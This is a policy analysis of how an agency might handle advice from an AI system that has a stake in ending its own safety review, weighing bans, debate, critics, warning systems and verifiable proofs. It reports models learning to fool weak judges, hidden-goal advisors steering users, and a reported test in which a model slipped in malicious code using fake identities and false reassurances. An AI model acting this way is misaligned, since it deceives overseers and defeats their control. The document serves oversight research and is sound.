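The agency might prefer an AI judge that could screen many arguments before staff saw them. In Carro's experiments, AI judges gained less from debate than people did. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (not quite statistically significant), and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The models probably knew many of the facts from their training, so they had less to learn from a debate.

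The researchers also instructed some AI judges to start with a mistaken belief. For these judges, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. The instructions may have been unclear about whether to keep or revise the belief, since the judges were told to take it seriously but also to change it for good reasons.

Larger panels of AI judges were not reliably better than small ones. When all the judges were copies of one model, they tended to adopt the majority's view, and those with the right answer gave in more often than those with the wrong one. Panels of seven judges based on several different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. The researchers had also given these judges different personalities, so the mix of models may not explain the improvement.

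*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such uneven results. An AI model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and the same model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed with the answer and why. A weaker model, which could see both the problem and the answer, then judged whether the answer was correct. Neither advisor had to defend something it thought was false.

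In three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. In those pairings, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often. The other two pairings showed no benefit.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings. A critic can also make a judge less careful. One of the judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one, when it mostly summarised what the critic had told it.

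Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals changed few verdicts. The agency might therefore get most of the benefit of a debate from one written critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the agency could test both conditions on past reviews before relying on a critic, by measuring whether the critic finds faults that staff miss and how often staff open the logs it cites.

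Weak judges may do better if they do not have to pick a winner. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested small AI judges on expert-level questions where two strong models disagreed and one was correct. The judges were right 49.2% of the time after a debate, 57.0% after reading two independent explanations, and 62.1% when the two models could change their minds and look for the source of their disagreement.

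The models settled on one answer in at least 96% of these cooperative discussions, and the judge almost always accepted it, so in effect the advisors made the decision. This can work if both advisors are honest, as the experiment assumed, but two systems seeking weaker supervision could agree on a false answer. The result for independent explanations is more useful to the agency, because it suggests that a weak judge may learn more from separate written opinions than from hearing advisors argue.

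### Training against a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate as a training method at Google DeepMind. The experiment is also relevant to an agency that only wants advice, because an advisor that practises on the same weak judge for long enough may learn the judge's blind spots, and the persuasion gap will then widen.

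Researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems, with a reward that depended on approval from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They used the correct answers only to measure the results. As training went on, the model learned to get the judge to approve wrong answers. The judge approved more and more solutions, while the share of correct ones peaked at 72.6% and then fell.

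In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, while a model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%. This stability matters more than the extra two points, because a developer that doesn't know the right answers cannot tell when to stop training.

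The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts got worse faster, but letting the first debater reply to the critic recovered part of the loss. The extra reply had not helped the normal judge. An agency with limited expertise might therefore need more rounds of debate than one whose staff can check a single critique properly.

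When the critic had no word limit, it soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will normally produce debaters that exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

Some critics were instructed to confirm correct solutions but learned to attack them anyway, because they were rewarded more for winning. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the right verdict, whether or not the solution was correct. The critic learned this only slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions well. This suggests that a critic that can identify the right verdict may still be unable to convince a weak judge of it.

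For the agency, the critic's training therefore matters as much as its instructions. A critic trained to win by any means would lead the agency to keep many unnecessary reviews, and staff might stop reading its objections after seeing many false ones.

### How debate changes as the ability gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what happens when a system is much more capable than its overseer. They had AI models of different strengths play four games, including debate, and rated each model separately as an overseer and as the system being overseen. They then compared these ratings with a rating of general ability, using the same scale as chess.

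On three of the four sets of questions, more capable judges usually chose better, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge, presumably because both sides of the debate improved together. On the fourth set, the ability of the judges and debaters made little difference.

From these results, Engels and colleagues estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time when the system being overseen is 400 points ahead of the overseer. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. They calculated the estimate from fitted curves rather than measuring it, and they assumed that the overseer can work in stages, checking a slightly stronger system that then helps check the next one. Their estimates for the other three games ranged from 9.4% to 13.5%, but an overseer could hardly ever win those by guessing, so the difference does not show that debate is several times safer.

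The 400-point gap here is between the judge and the debaters, not between the two debaters as in the earlier rating example. Most of the debate experiments used two copies of the same model, so they provide almost no evidence about a critic that argues less well than the advisor, as the agency's critic probably would.

### A second system that warns the user

The strongest evidence that a weaker system can help against a stronger one comes from an experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, which used a different design. Some participants had a second AI system that read their conversation with the advisor. After each of the advisor's messages, it either did nothing or privately sent the participant a short warning with one suggested action. It could not block anything or see the advisor's hidden reasoning.

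Each person made four decisions: whom to hire, which files to let a coding assistant access, which strategy to present to a company board and which fund to invest in. The advisor had a hidden goal in two of these, chosen at random, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate, and was honest in the other two. The advisor was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warning system was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

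With the warning system, the share of decisions that went the way the dishonest advisor wanted fell from 65.4% to 30.4%. The drop was largest for the investment decision, at 45 percentage points. For the hiring decision, it was 19 points and not statistically significant.

The warnings also reduced the success of honest advisors by 8.6 points. In the hiring decision, for example, the warning system too often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the user. Some of the extra caution did little harm. People who refused a coding assistant access to a folder often offered to send it just the files it needed.

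These warnings lowered *f* far more than *t*, unlike most of the one-time notices tested on chatbot users. If half of all advice were honest, a fall of 35.0 points in *f* and 8.6 in *t* would raise accuracy by about 13 points. If more than about 80% were honest, the warnings would cause more mistakes than they prevented. These estimates are approximate because people who resisted the dishonest advisor did not always make the best choice. The agency might accept the extra mistakes, since most would only keep an unnecessary review in place.

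Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of simulations in which AI models played the users. In each of seven model families, the strongest model was the advisor and the weakest was the user. Dishonest advisors succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warning system. Their success rate fell to 13.5% with a warning system no more capable than the user and to 10.8% with one as capable as the advisor, so the weaker system gave most of the protection of the stronger one.

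The simulated users followed warnings more closely than people did, so the agency should expect slightly less protection with real users. The warnings also hurt honest advisors more in the simulations, reducing their success by 14.8 points. Dishonest advisors succeeded 23 points less often when the warning explained the problem than when it only stated the level of risk.

### Arguing against the advisor or watching its conduct

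The two designs detect different problems. An opposing advisor can show that a claim is false even if the advisor who made it believed it and presented it calmly. A warning system looks for signs of manipulation, such as pressure that increases after the user objects, so it could easily miss a polite, well-organised answer that leaves out the most important test result. Akbulut and colleagues found that manipulative tactics did not reliably predict success, which is a reason not to depend on conduct alone.

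| | Opposing advisor | Warning system |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Argue for another answer or find errors | Comment privately on the advisor's conduct |
| What it needs | Knowledge of the subject and access to the evidence | Access to the conversation |
| Result with people | Correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (Carro and colleagues) and from 63.2% to 70.1% (Rahman and colleagues) | Harmful steering fell from 65.4% to 30.4% (Wachowiak and colleagues) |
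| Evidence when it is weaker than the advisor | Very little | One experiment with people, plus simulations |
| Likely mistakes | Losing to a better arguer, or winning with a false objection | Missing a calm falsehood, or flagging honest advice |

The experiments with people do not show whether debate or warnings work better. The debate experiments compared judges' answers before and after a debate, while the warning experiment compared people with and without protection from an advisor that was trying to mislead them, and the questions also differed. The two designs also overlap in practice. Users in the investment task were sometimes warned to stick to their own calculations because these favoured a better fund, which is partly an argument about the answer.

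Whether the agency needs a warning system or a critic depends on how staff use the AI. If they talk to it freely, a warning system can follow each conversation and is cheap to add. If they receive only short written answers to fixed questions, the AI has little chance to pressure them, and a critic with access to the logs would be more useful. The agency could also use both, but none of these experiments tested the combination.

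A warning system can also have a stake in the answer. In the main simulations it came from the same family of models as the advisor, and it still helped because the researchers had told it to protect the user. A developer's own model might be less likely to warn staff about arguments for weaker supervision, and staff could easily take the lack of a warning as reassurance. The agency should choose the warning system as carefully as a replacement advisor.

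### How far the results reach

All the accuracy figures come from questions with known answers, because researchers could not have scored others. The agency's question about past test runs has a known answer, but its forecasts and value judgments do not. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had models debate moral dilemmas and other contested questions, and could measure only which side won. When the debaters took turns, the AI judge favoured the one that spoke second. An agency that lets the developer's system speak first might therefore give the critic a slight advantage, though nobody has shown that human judges would react the same way.

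The experiments with people also used less capable advisors than an agency may soon face, since GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all have more capable successors. Debate might become more useful as critics improve, or less useful as arguments become too hard for people to follow. Estimates by Engels and colleagues suggest it will become less useful, but they rest on fitted curves and simple games.

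None of the advisors had a real stake in its own oversight. The researchers assigned the positions or hidden goals, and the judges' decisions had no effect on what the systems could do afterwards. Two of the 14 scenarios in the warning study came closer to such a stake. In one, a model played a confined AI system asking its safety operator for internet access. In the other, a model played a researcher pressing a safety reviewer to release an AI system despite three unresolved faults. But the models were playing roles in a simulation, and the overall averages combine these two scenarios with unrelated decisions such as buying software.

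A system with a real stake might also be dishonest much less often than the advisors in these experiments. In most of the experiments, the advisor had to argue for the wrong side about half the time, whereas a capable system could give good advice for months and mislead staff only about the review. Staff would then have little reason to suspect its advice about the review, and the warnings they had received before then would mostly have been false alarms.

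The agency could fill some of these gaps with its own tests. It could take past reviews whose results are now known, tell the developer's system to argue for the wrong conclusion in some of them, and pit critics and warning systems of different strengths against it. The agency's staff would judge each case, with access to the logs and the usual time to decide. The agency would then learn how much weaker than the developer's system a critic or warning system can be and still protect the people who make the real decisions from being misled.

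## Does a large enough persuasion gap leave only a ban?

Most of the alternatives to a ban get weaker as the advisor gets better at arguing. In the rating example, an advisor far ahead of its critic won nearly every debate, including those in which it was wrong. A supporter of a ban could turn this into a general argument:

1. Every remedy short of exclusion lets some of the system's advice reach the overseer.
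2. A persuasive enough system can move any overseer it reaches, whatever the truth.
3. A remedy fails if the overseer's decision no longer depends on the truth.

If all of this holds, the agency can protect itself only by refusing to hear the system.

Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a blog essay, applies similar reasoning to everyday arguments. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, it is rational to keep one's earlier opinion. The writer would rather not hear such an argument at all and, if made to listen, would agree that it makes sense but refuse to change opinion. Officials would find this refusal harder to keep up than a ban, because anyone convinced by the case for dropping the review would have to tell colleagues that this was no reason to act on it.

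### How much of the advice gets through

Some remedies let people see all of the advice. The warning system that Wachowiak and colleagues tested could comment on the advisor's messages but not block them. Other remedies exclude part of the advice. Recusal keeps a system from advising on one question, and a rule that it may only list records excludes its reasoning. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) mentions another partial barrier, a filter that paraphrases an AI system's messages before people read them, which may remove some of their persuasive force.

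Partial exclusion can move the problem to someone else. A technical team that screens the advice shields the final decision makers, but the team reads all of it, so a persuasive system only has to convince the team. The premise therefore holds in a weaker form, because somebody will read something the system wrote unless the agency shuts it out completely. The danger depends on what that person reads and whether they must judge it by how convincing it sounds.

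### Whether a system can move anyone

Nobody has shown that an AI system can persuade any listener of anything, but listeners in one experiment barely distinguished true claims from false ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders succeeded 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. In the first trials, where participants' initial confidence averaged 90, falsehoods succeeded 60% of the time. In the final trials, where it averaged 47, falsehoods succeeded 78% of the time and truths 81%. People who start with a firm view seem to keep some resistance to persuasion, so the agency's staff have reason to study the logs before they hear any advice.

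Researchers disagree about how well AI persuasion would work on the people who control AI systems. Levy and colleagues asked eight researchers to rank, by risk, five scenarios in which an AI system talks someone into weakening controls on AI. Nearly every scenario received every rank. Those who gave low estimates tended to stress practical barriers, such as monitoring and the difficulty of coordinating many copies of a system over a long time. Those who gave high estimates seemed to assume the system would get past these barriers.

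Levy and colleagues also break the danger into four steps that must all happen: a person discusses the subject with the system, the system attempts persuasion, the attempt works, and the resulting decision takes effect. The premise concerns only the third step. A system that could persuade anyone would still achieve little if the official it persuaded could not drop the review on their own.

An equally able opponent can also make the decision depend on the truth again, as it did in the rating example. This could work even if the staff were far less capable than either system, as long as the truth still gave one side an advantage and the staff could tell who had won.

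A weaker judge can sometimes reject a stronger model's wrong answers without a critic's help, but its judgment can fail when the subject is too difficult. In a test reported in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions while a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, challenged it. Even when the researchers told Sonnet that it faced a smaller model and should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted only 9.1% of the wrong answers. On a harder set of questions, Sonnet gave its own answers and was no longer trying to mislead Haiku, yet Haiku accepted 32.1% of the wrong answers and only 25.0% of the right ones.

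### Advice that staff can check

The premise is weakest for advice that the overseer can verify without trusting the speaker. A computer can check a formal proof, staff can rerun a test, and anyone with access can open a cited log. The overseer accepts only what passes the check and gives no weight to the argument around it.

The clearest case is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics, and Anthropic was about to make its stock market debut. The advice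 therefore came from a source with a stake in the answer, was far too long for anyone to read, and was only partly understood by the person presenting it. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified that the proof was correct.

Their statement, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reprints in *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), explains why they were so sure. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and several independent programs then checked the proof. Two of those programs have themselves been formally proven never to accept a false proof. The checks also ran on an inert copy, so that any malicious code in the original could not affect them.

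People still had to judge whether the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but they could do that in advance. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof appeared, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could choose what would count as success.

Lean's official guide, *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, recommends this order when a proof may be malicious, and it lists "unaligned AI" as one of the high-risk cases. The person checking writes the statement in a trusted environment, and a tool then compares it with what the submitted code proves. The guide warns that a misleading statement can still defeat the check. In a Lean community discussion, one participant called it an "easy trap" to let an untrusted AI system generate the statement.

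A valid proof of the wrong statement could easily mislead people. In December 2026, Anthropic released a proof that settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians had answered the same question for some Banach spaces, a broader class, in the 1980s. A proof about those Banach spaces would have passed every checker without settling the open problem. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) therefore examined the statement separately and confirmed that it concerned Hilbert spaces. The auditors also removed a condition from the statement to check that the proof would then fail.

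A ban can cover an AI's arguments and still allow proofs that are quick to check. A mathematician quoted on skybrian-links, a page of web links, refused to read a 12-page argument written by an AI system and asked for a version in Lean, a formal proof language. It came four hours later, and the mathematician checked it in less than five minutes.

Few claims outside mathematics come with a proof, but random checks can sometimes serve a similar purpose. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a procedure in which a person, before hearing the system defend a claim, lists everything that must be true for the claim to hold. The person then draws items at random, checks each against fixed records, and rejects the claim if any item fails. If the claim is false, each draw has a known minimum chance of exposing it, however well the system argues, so the person can work out beforehand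 how many passes to require.

Suppose the developer's system claims that none of last year's 1,024 test runs showed dangerous behaviour. Staff open logs at random and fail to recognise one dangerous log in ten. If 5% of the runs were dangerous, each draw has a 4.5% chance of exposing the false claim, and after 66 draws the chance that staff have found nothing is below 5%. If only one run was dangerous, they would need about 3,400 draws to reach the same level and would do better to read all the logs. Random checks therefore work well when many runs were dangerous, but they can easily miss a single dangerous run, which may be what the agency fears most.

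The guarantee also depends on how reliably people carry out the checks, and nobody has yet measured that for this procedure. A system could supply accurate records in a form that makes people more likely to err when checking them. The agency could reduce that risk by fetching the records itself.

### Why the review is harder to check than a proof

The claim that "the review is no longer needed" combines several claims, some of which staff can check. They can use the logs to see whether past reviews found serious faults, and they can plant similar faults in a copy of the system to see whether the developer's own tests catch them. But logs cannot establish that the next version will resemble the last one, and the conclusion also depends on the other forecasts and value judgments that a debate could not settle.

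The guarantee in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* does not cover contested judgments or questions about how a program behaves on every possible input. The safety of a new AI system depends largely on how it behaves on inputs nobody has tried.

A persuasive system could support a conclusion with true facts that don't establish it. It might offer 20 such facts, all in favour of ending the review. Staff who verified each one could easily feel they had verified the conclusion too. Checking the facts would not reveal what the system had left out, so the agency has to decide for itself which facts it needs, just as a careful user of Lean writes the statement to be proved before accepting a proof.

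### Criteria, delay and a way back

Even when staff cannot find out whether the advice is true, a remedy can reduce the harm from it. In the earlier example of disclosure, a notice did not improve accuracy, but it led the agency to drop fewer necessary reviews. That notice failed completely by the standard of the third premise, but an agency that mainly fears dropping a necessary review would still want it. A ban would also fail that standard if the staff's own judgment were no better than a coin toss, because their decisions still would not depend on the truth.

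The agency can limit the room for persuasion by fixing its criteria before it hears from the system. For example, it might announce that it will consider dropping the review only after eight reviews in a row find no serious fault and the developer's own tests find at least 19 of 20 planted faults. The system could then help to show that the developer has met these conditions, but it could not get the review dropped by arguing that they are unreasonable. Any change to the conditions should apply only to later requests. Otherwise, the system could argue for easier conditions whenever the developer failed to meet the existing ones.

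Criteria can also be badly chosen. If each review has a 10% chance of finding a serious fault, there is a 43% chance that eight in a row will be clean. The agency would need 29 clean reviews to bring that chance below 5%, and by then the early ones would concern systems long out of use. Staff should do this calculation themselves when they set the criteria, since a system that helped to write the criteria could make them too easy to meet.

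Delay also helps, because the effect of persuasion can fade and outsiders have time to find mistakes. The agency loses little by waiting if the review stays in force, though the developer would have to release more slowly. The system must have no further contact with the staff during the delay, or it could use the extra time to strengthen its case.

If the agency decides to drop the review, it can make the decision easy to reverse. It could exempt one minor version for six months while its staff kept running the same tests without delaying the release. If those tests found a serious fault that the developer had missed, the review would resume automatically. The exemption would expire unless the agency renewed it, so a single persuasive conversation could not end the review permanently.

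Some consequences would remain after the agency changed its mind. If the developer had published the model's weights (the files needed to run it), anyone could keep a copy. The agency might also have moved its reviewers to other work. It should therefore begin with releases that the developer can withdraw, and keep the review team together until the trial ends.

### How advice gets around a ban

The assumption that advice will reach the overseer also applies under a ban. Levy and colleagues expect people to use AI systems for many smaller decisions about controlling AI, such as whether to use a monitoring system or what permissions to give an AI agent. Staff who are barred from asking the system whether to drop the review could still ask it how to shorten the test schedule, and the answer could lead them in the same direction. The developer's lobbyists could also use the system's help to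 write their submissions, and staff could read a journalist's interview with it.

An AI system can also conceal that it is giving the advice. In a July 2026 test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Levy and colleagues report that the model submitted the code under a false identity, endorsed it from a second fake account and sent emails pressing the project's maintainer to approve it. When a user asked questions, it gave false reassurances. The attempt failed because people were vigilant. A ban on taking advice from AI systems would do little to protect someone who mistakes the second account for another person.

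Someone must also enforce the ban, and they usually have to read a message to decide whether it counts as advocacy. The enforcer then becomes the person the system has to convince. The agency could avoid this by cutting off all contact between the system and the staff who handle the review. That would be easier to enforce than a rule about content, but the staff would lose the system's help in finding records.

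Even if some advice gets past a ban, the ban may still be better than no safeguard, because a system that can reach officials only through lobbyists and newspapers cannot answer their objections one by one. But the advice that gets through comes without the notice, critic or record checks that the agency would have added if it had asked for it openly.

### When an alternative beats a ban

Suppose the staff would be right 60% of the time without the system's advice. An alternative to a ban is then worth having only if it raises their accuracy above 60%. If half the system's claims are true, the staff's acceptance rate must be more than 20 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones.

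The persuaders in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* fell short of that. Their overall success rates of 81% and 71% would make the staff right 55% of the time. The rates from the first trials, when listeners were more confident, would make them right 61% of the time, and the rates from the final trials 51.5%. Which side of the line a judge falls on can also depend on how hard the subject is. Haiku's verdicts on Sonnet's own answers imply an accuracy of 76% on the science questions and 46% on the harder set.

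Accuracy gives all mistakes equal weight, however. Suppose that 50 of 100 reviews are safe to drop and 50 are necessary. Deciding alone, the staff would drop 20 of the safe ones and 10 of the necessary ones, and so be right 60 times. Suppose also that wrongly dropping a review is three times as bad as keeping an unnecessary one. The table applies these assumptions to the earlier worked examples, with some figures rounded.

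| Procedure | Right decisions | Unnecessary reviews kept | Necessary reviews dropped | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every review | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Staff decide alone under a ban | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Highly persuasive advisor, unopposed | 52.5 | 2.5 | 45 | 137.5 |
| The same advisor with a notice about its stake | 52.5 | 17.5 | 30 | 107.5 |
| The same advisor, screened by a technical team | 75 | 7 | 18 | 61 |
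| Debate with an equally skilled critic | 76 | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| Debate, advisor 400 points ahead | 60 | 1.5 | 38 | 115.5 |
| Debate, critic 400 points ahead | 60 | 38 | 1.5 | 42.5 |

Three of these procedures are about 60% accurate, but their costs range from 42.5 to 115.5. A debate against a stronger critic has the lowest cost in the table, although the staff are no more accurate with it than alone. Screening the advice raises accuracy to 75% but still costs slightly more than a ban, because too many false claims get through. Keeping every review also costs less than letting the staff decide alone, so an agency that bans the advice should not assume that its own judgment is the best substitute.

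This comparison changes if the decision is reversible, because wrongly dropping a review then does less harm. If it did only one and a half times as much harm as an unnecessary review, the total harm would be 30 with an equal debate, about 34 with screened advice, 45 with staff deciding alone, and 50 with every review kept. It would still be 70 with the unopposed advisor. Equal debate and screened advice would then both be clearly worth having.

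The break-even point also depends on how accurate the staff are alone. If they were right 75% of the time without advice, they would have to accept true claims at least 50 percentage points more often than false ones before the advice improved their accuracy. Expert staff therefore lose less from a ban, though they may also be better at judging advice. The same effect appears with recusal. When the staff were right 70% of the time alone, the replacement advisor in the earlier example was worth having only if the chance that it secretly shared the stake was below 49%. When they were right 60% of the time, that limit was 78%.

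The advisor's honesty can matter more than any of this. Suppose staff deciding alone still dropped the same share of the reviews that are safe to drop and the same share of the necessary ones. An unopposed advisor would then make their decisions more accurate once 56% of its claims were true. If dropping a necessary review were three times as bad as keeping one that could safely be dropped, the advisor would help overall only once about 79% of its claims were true. The agency could estimate that share from past cases, but a good record on routine questions would not show that the system is equally honest about its own review.

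The figures for a ban also assume that no advice gets through. If unlabelled advice reached the staff in one case in five and affected them as much as the unopposed advisor does, the cost of a ban would rise from 60 to about 76. Keeping every review by default would avoid most of that risk, because leaked advice could then do harm only by persuading the agency to give up the default.
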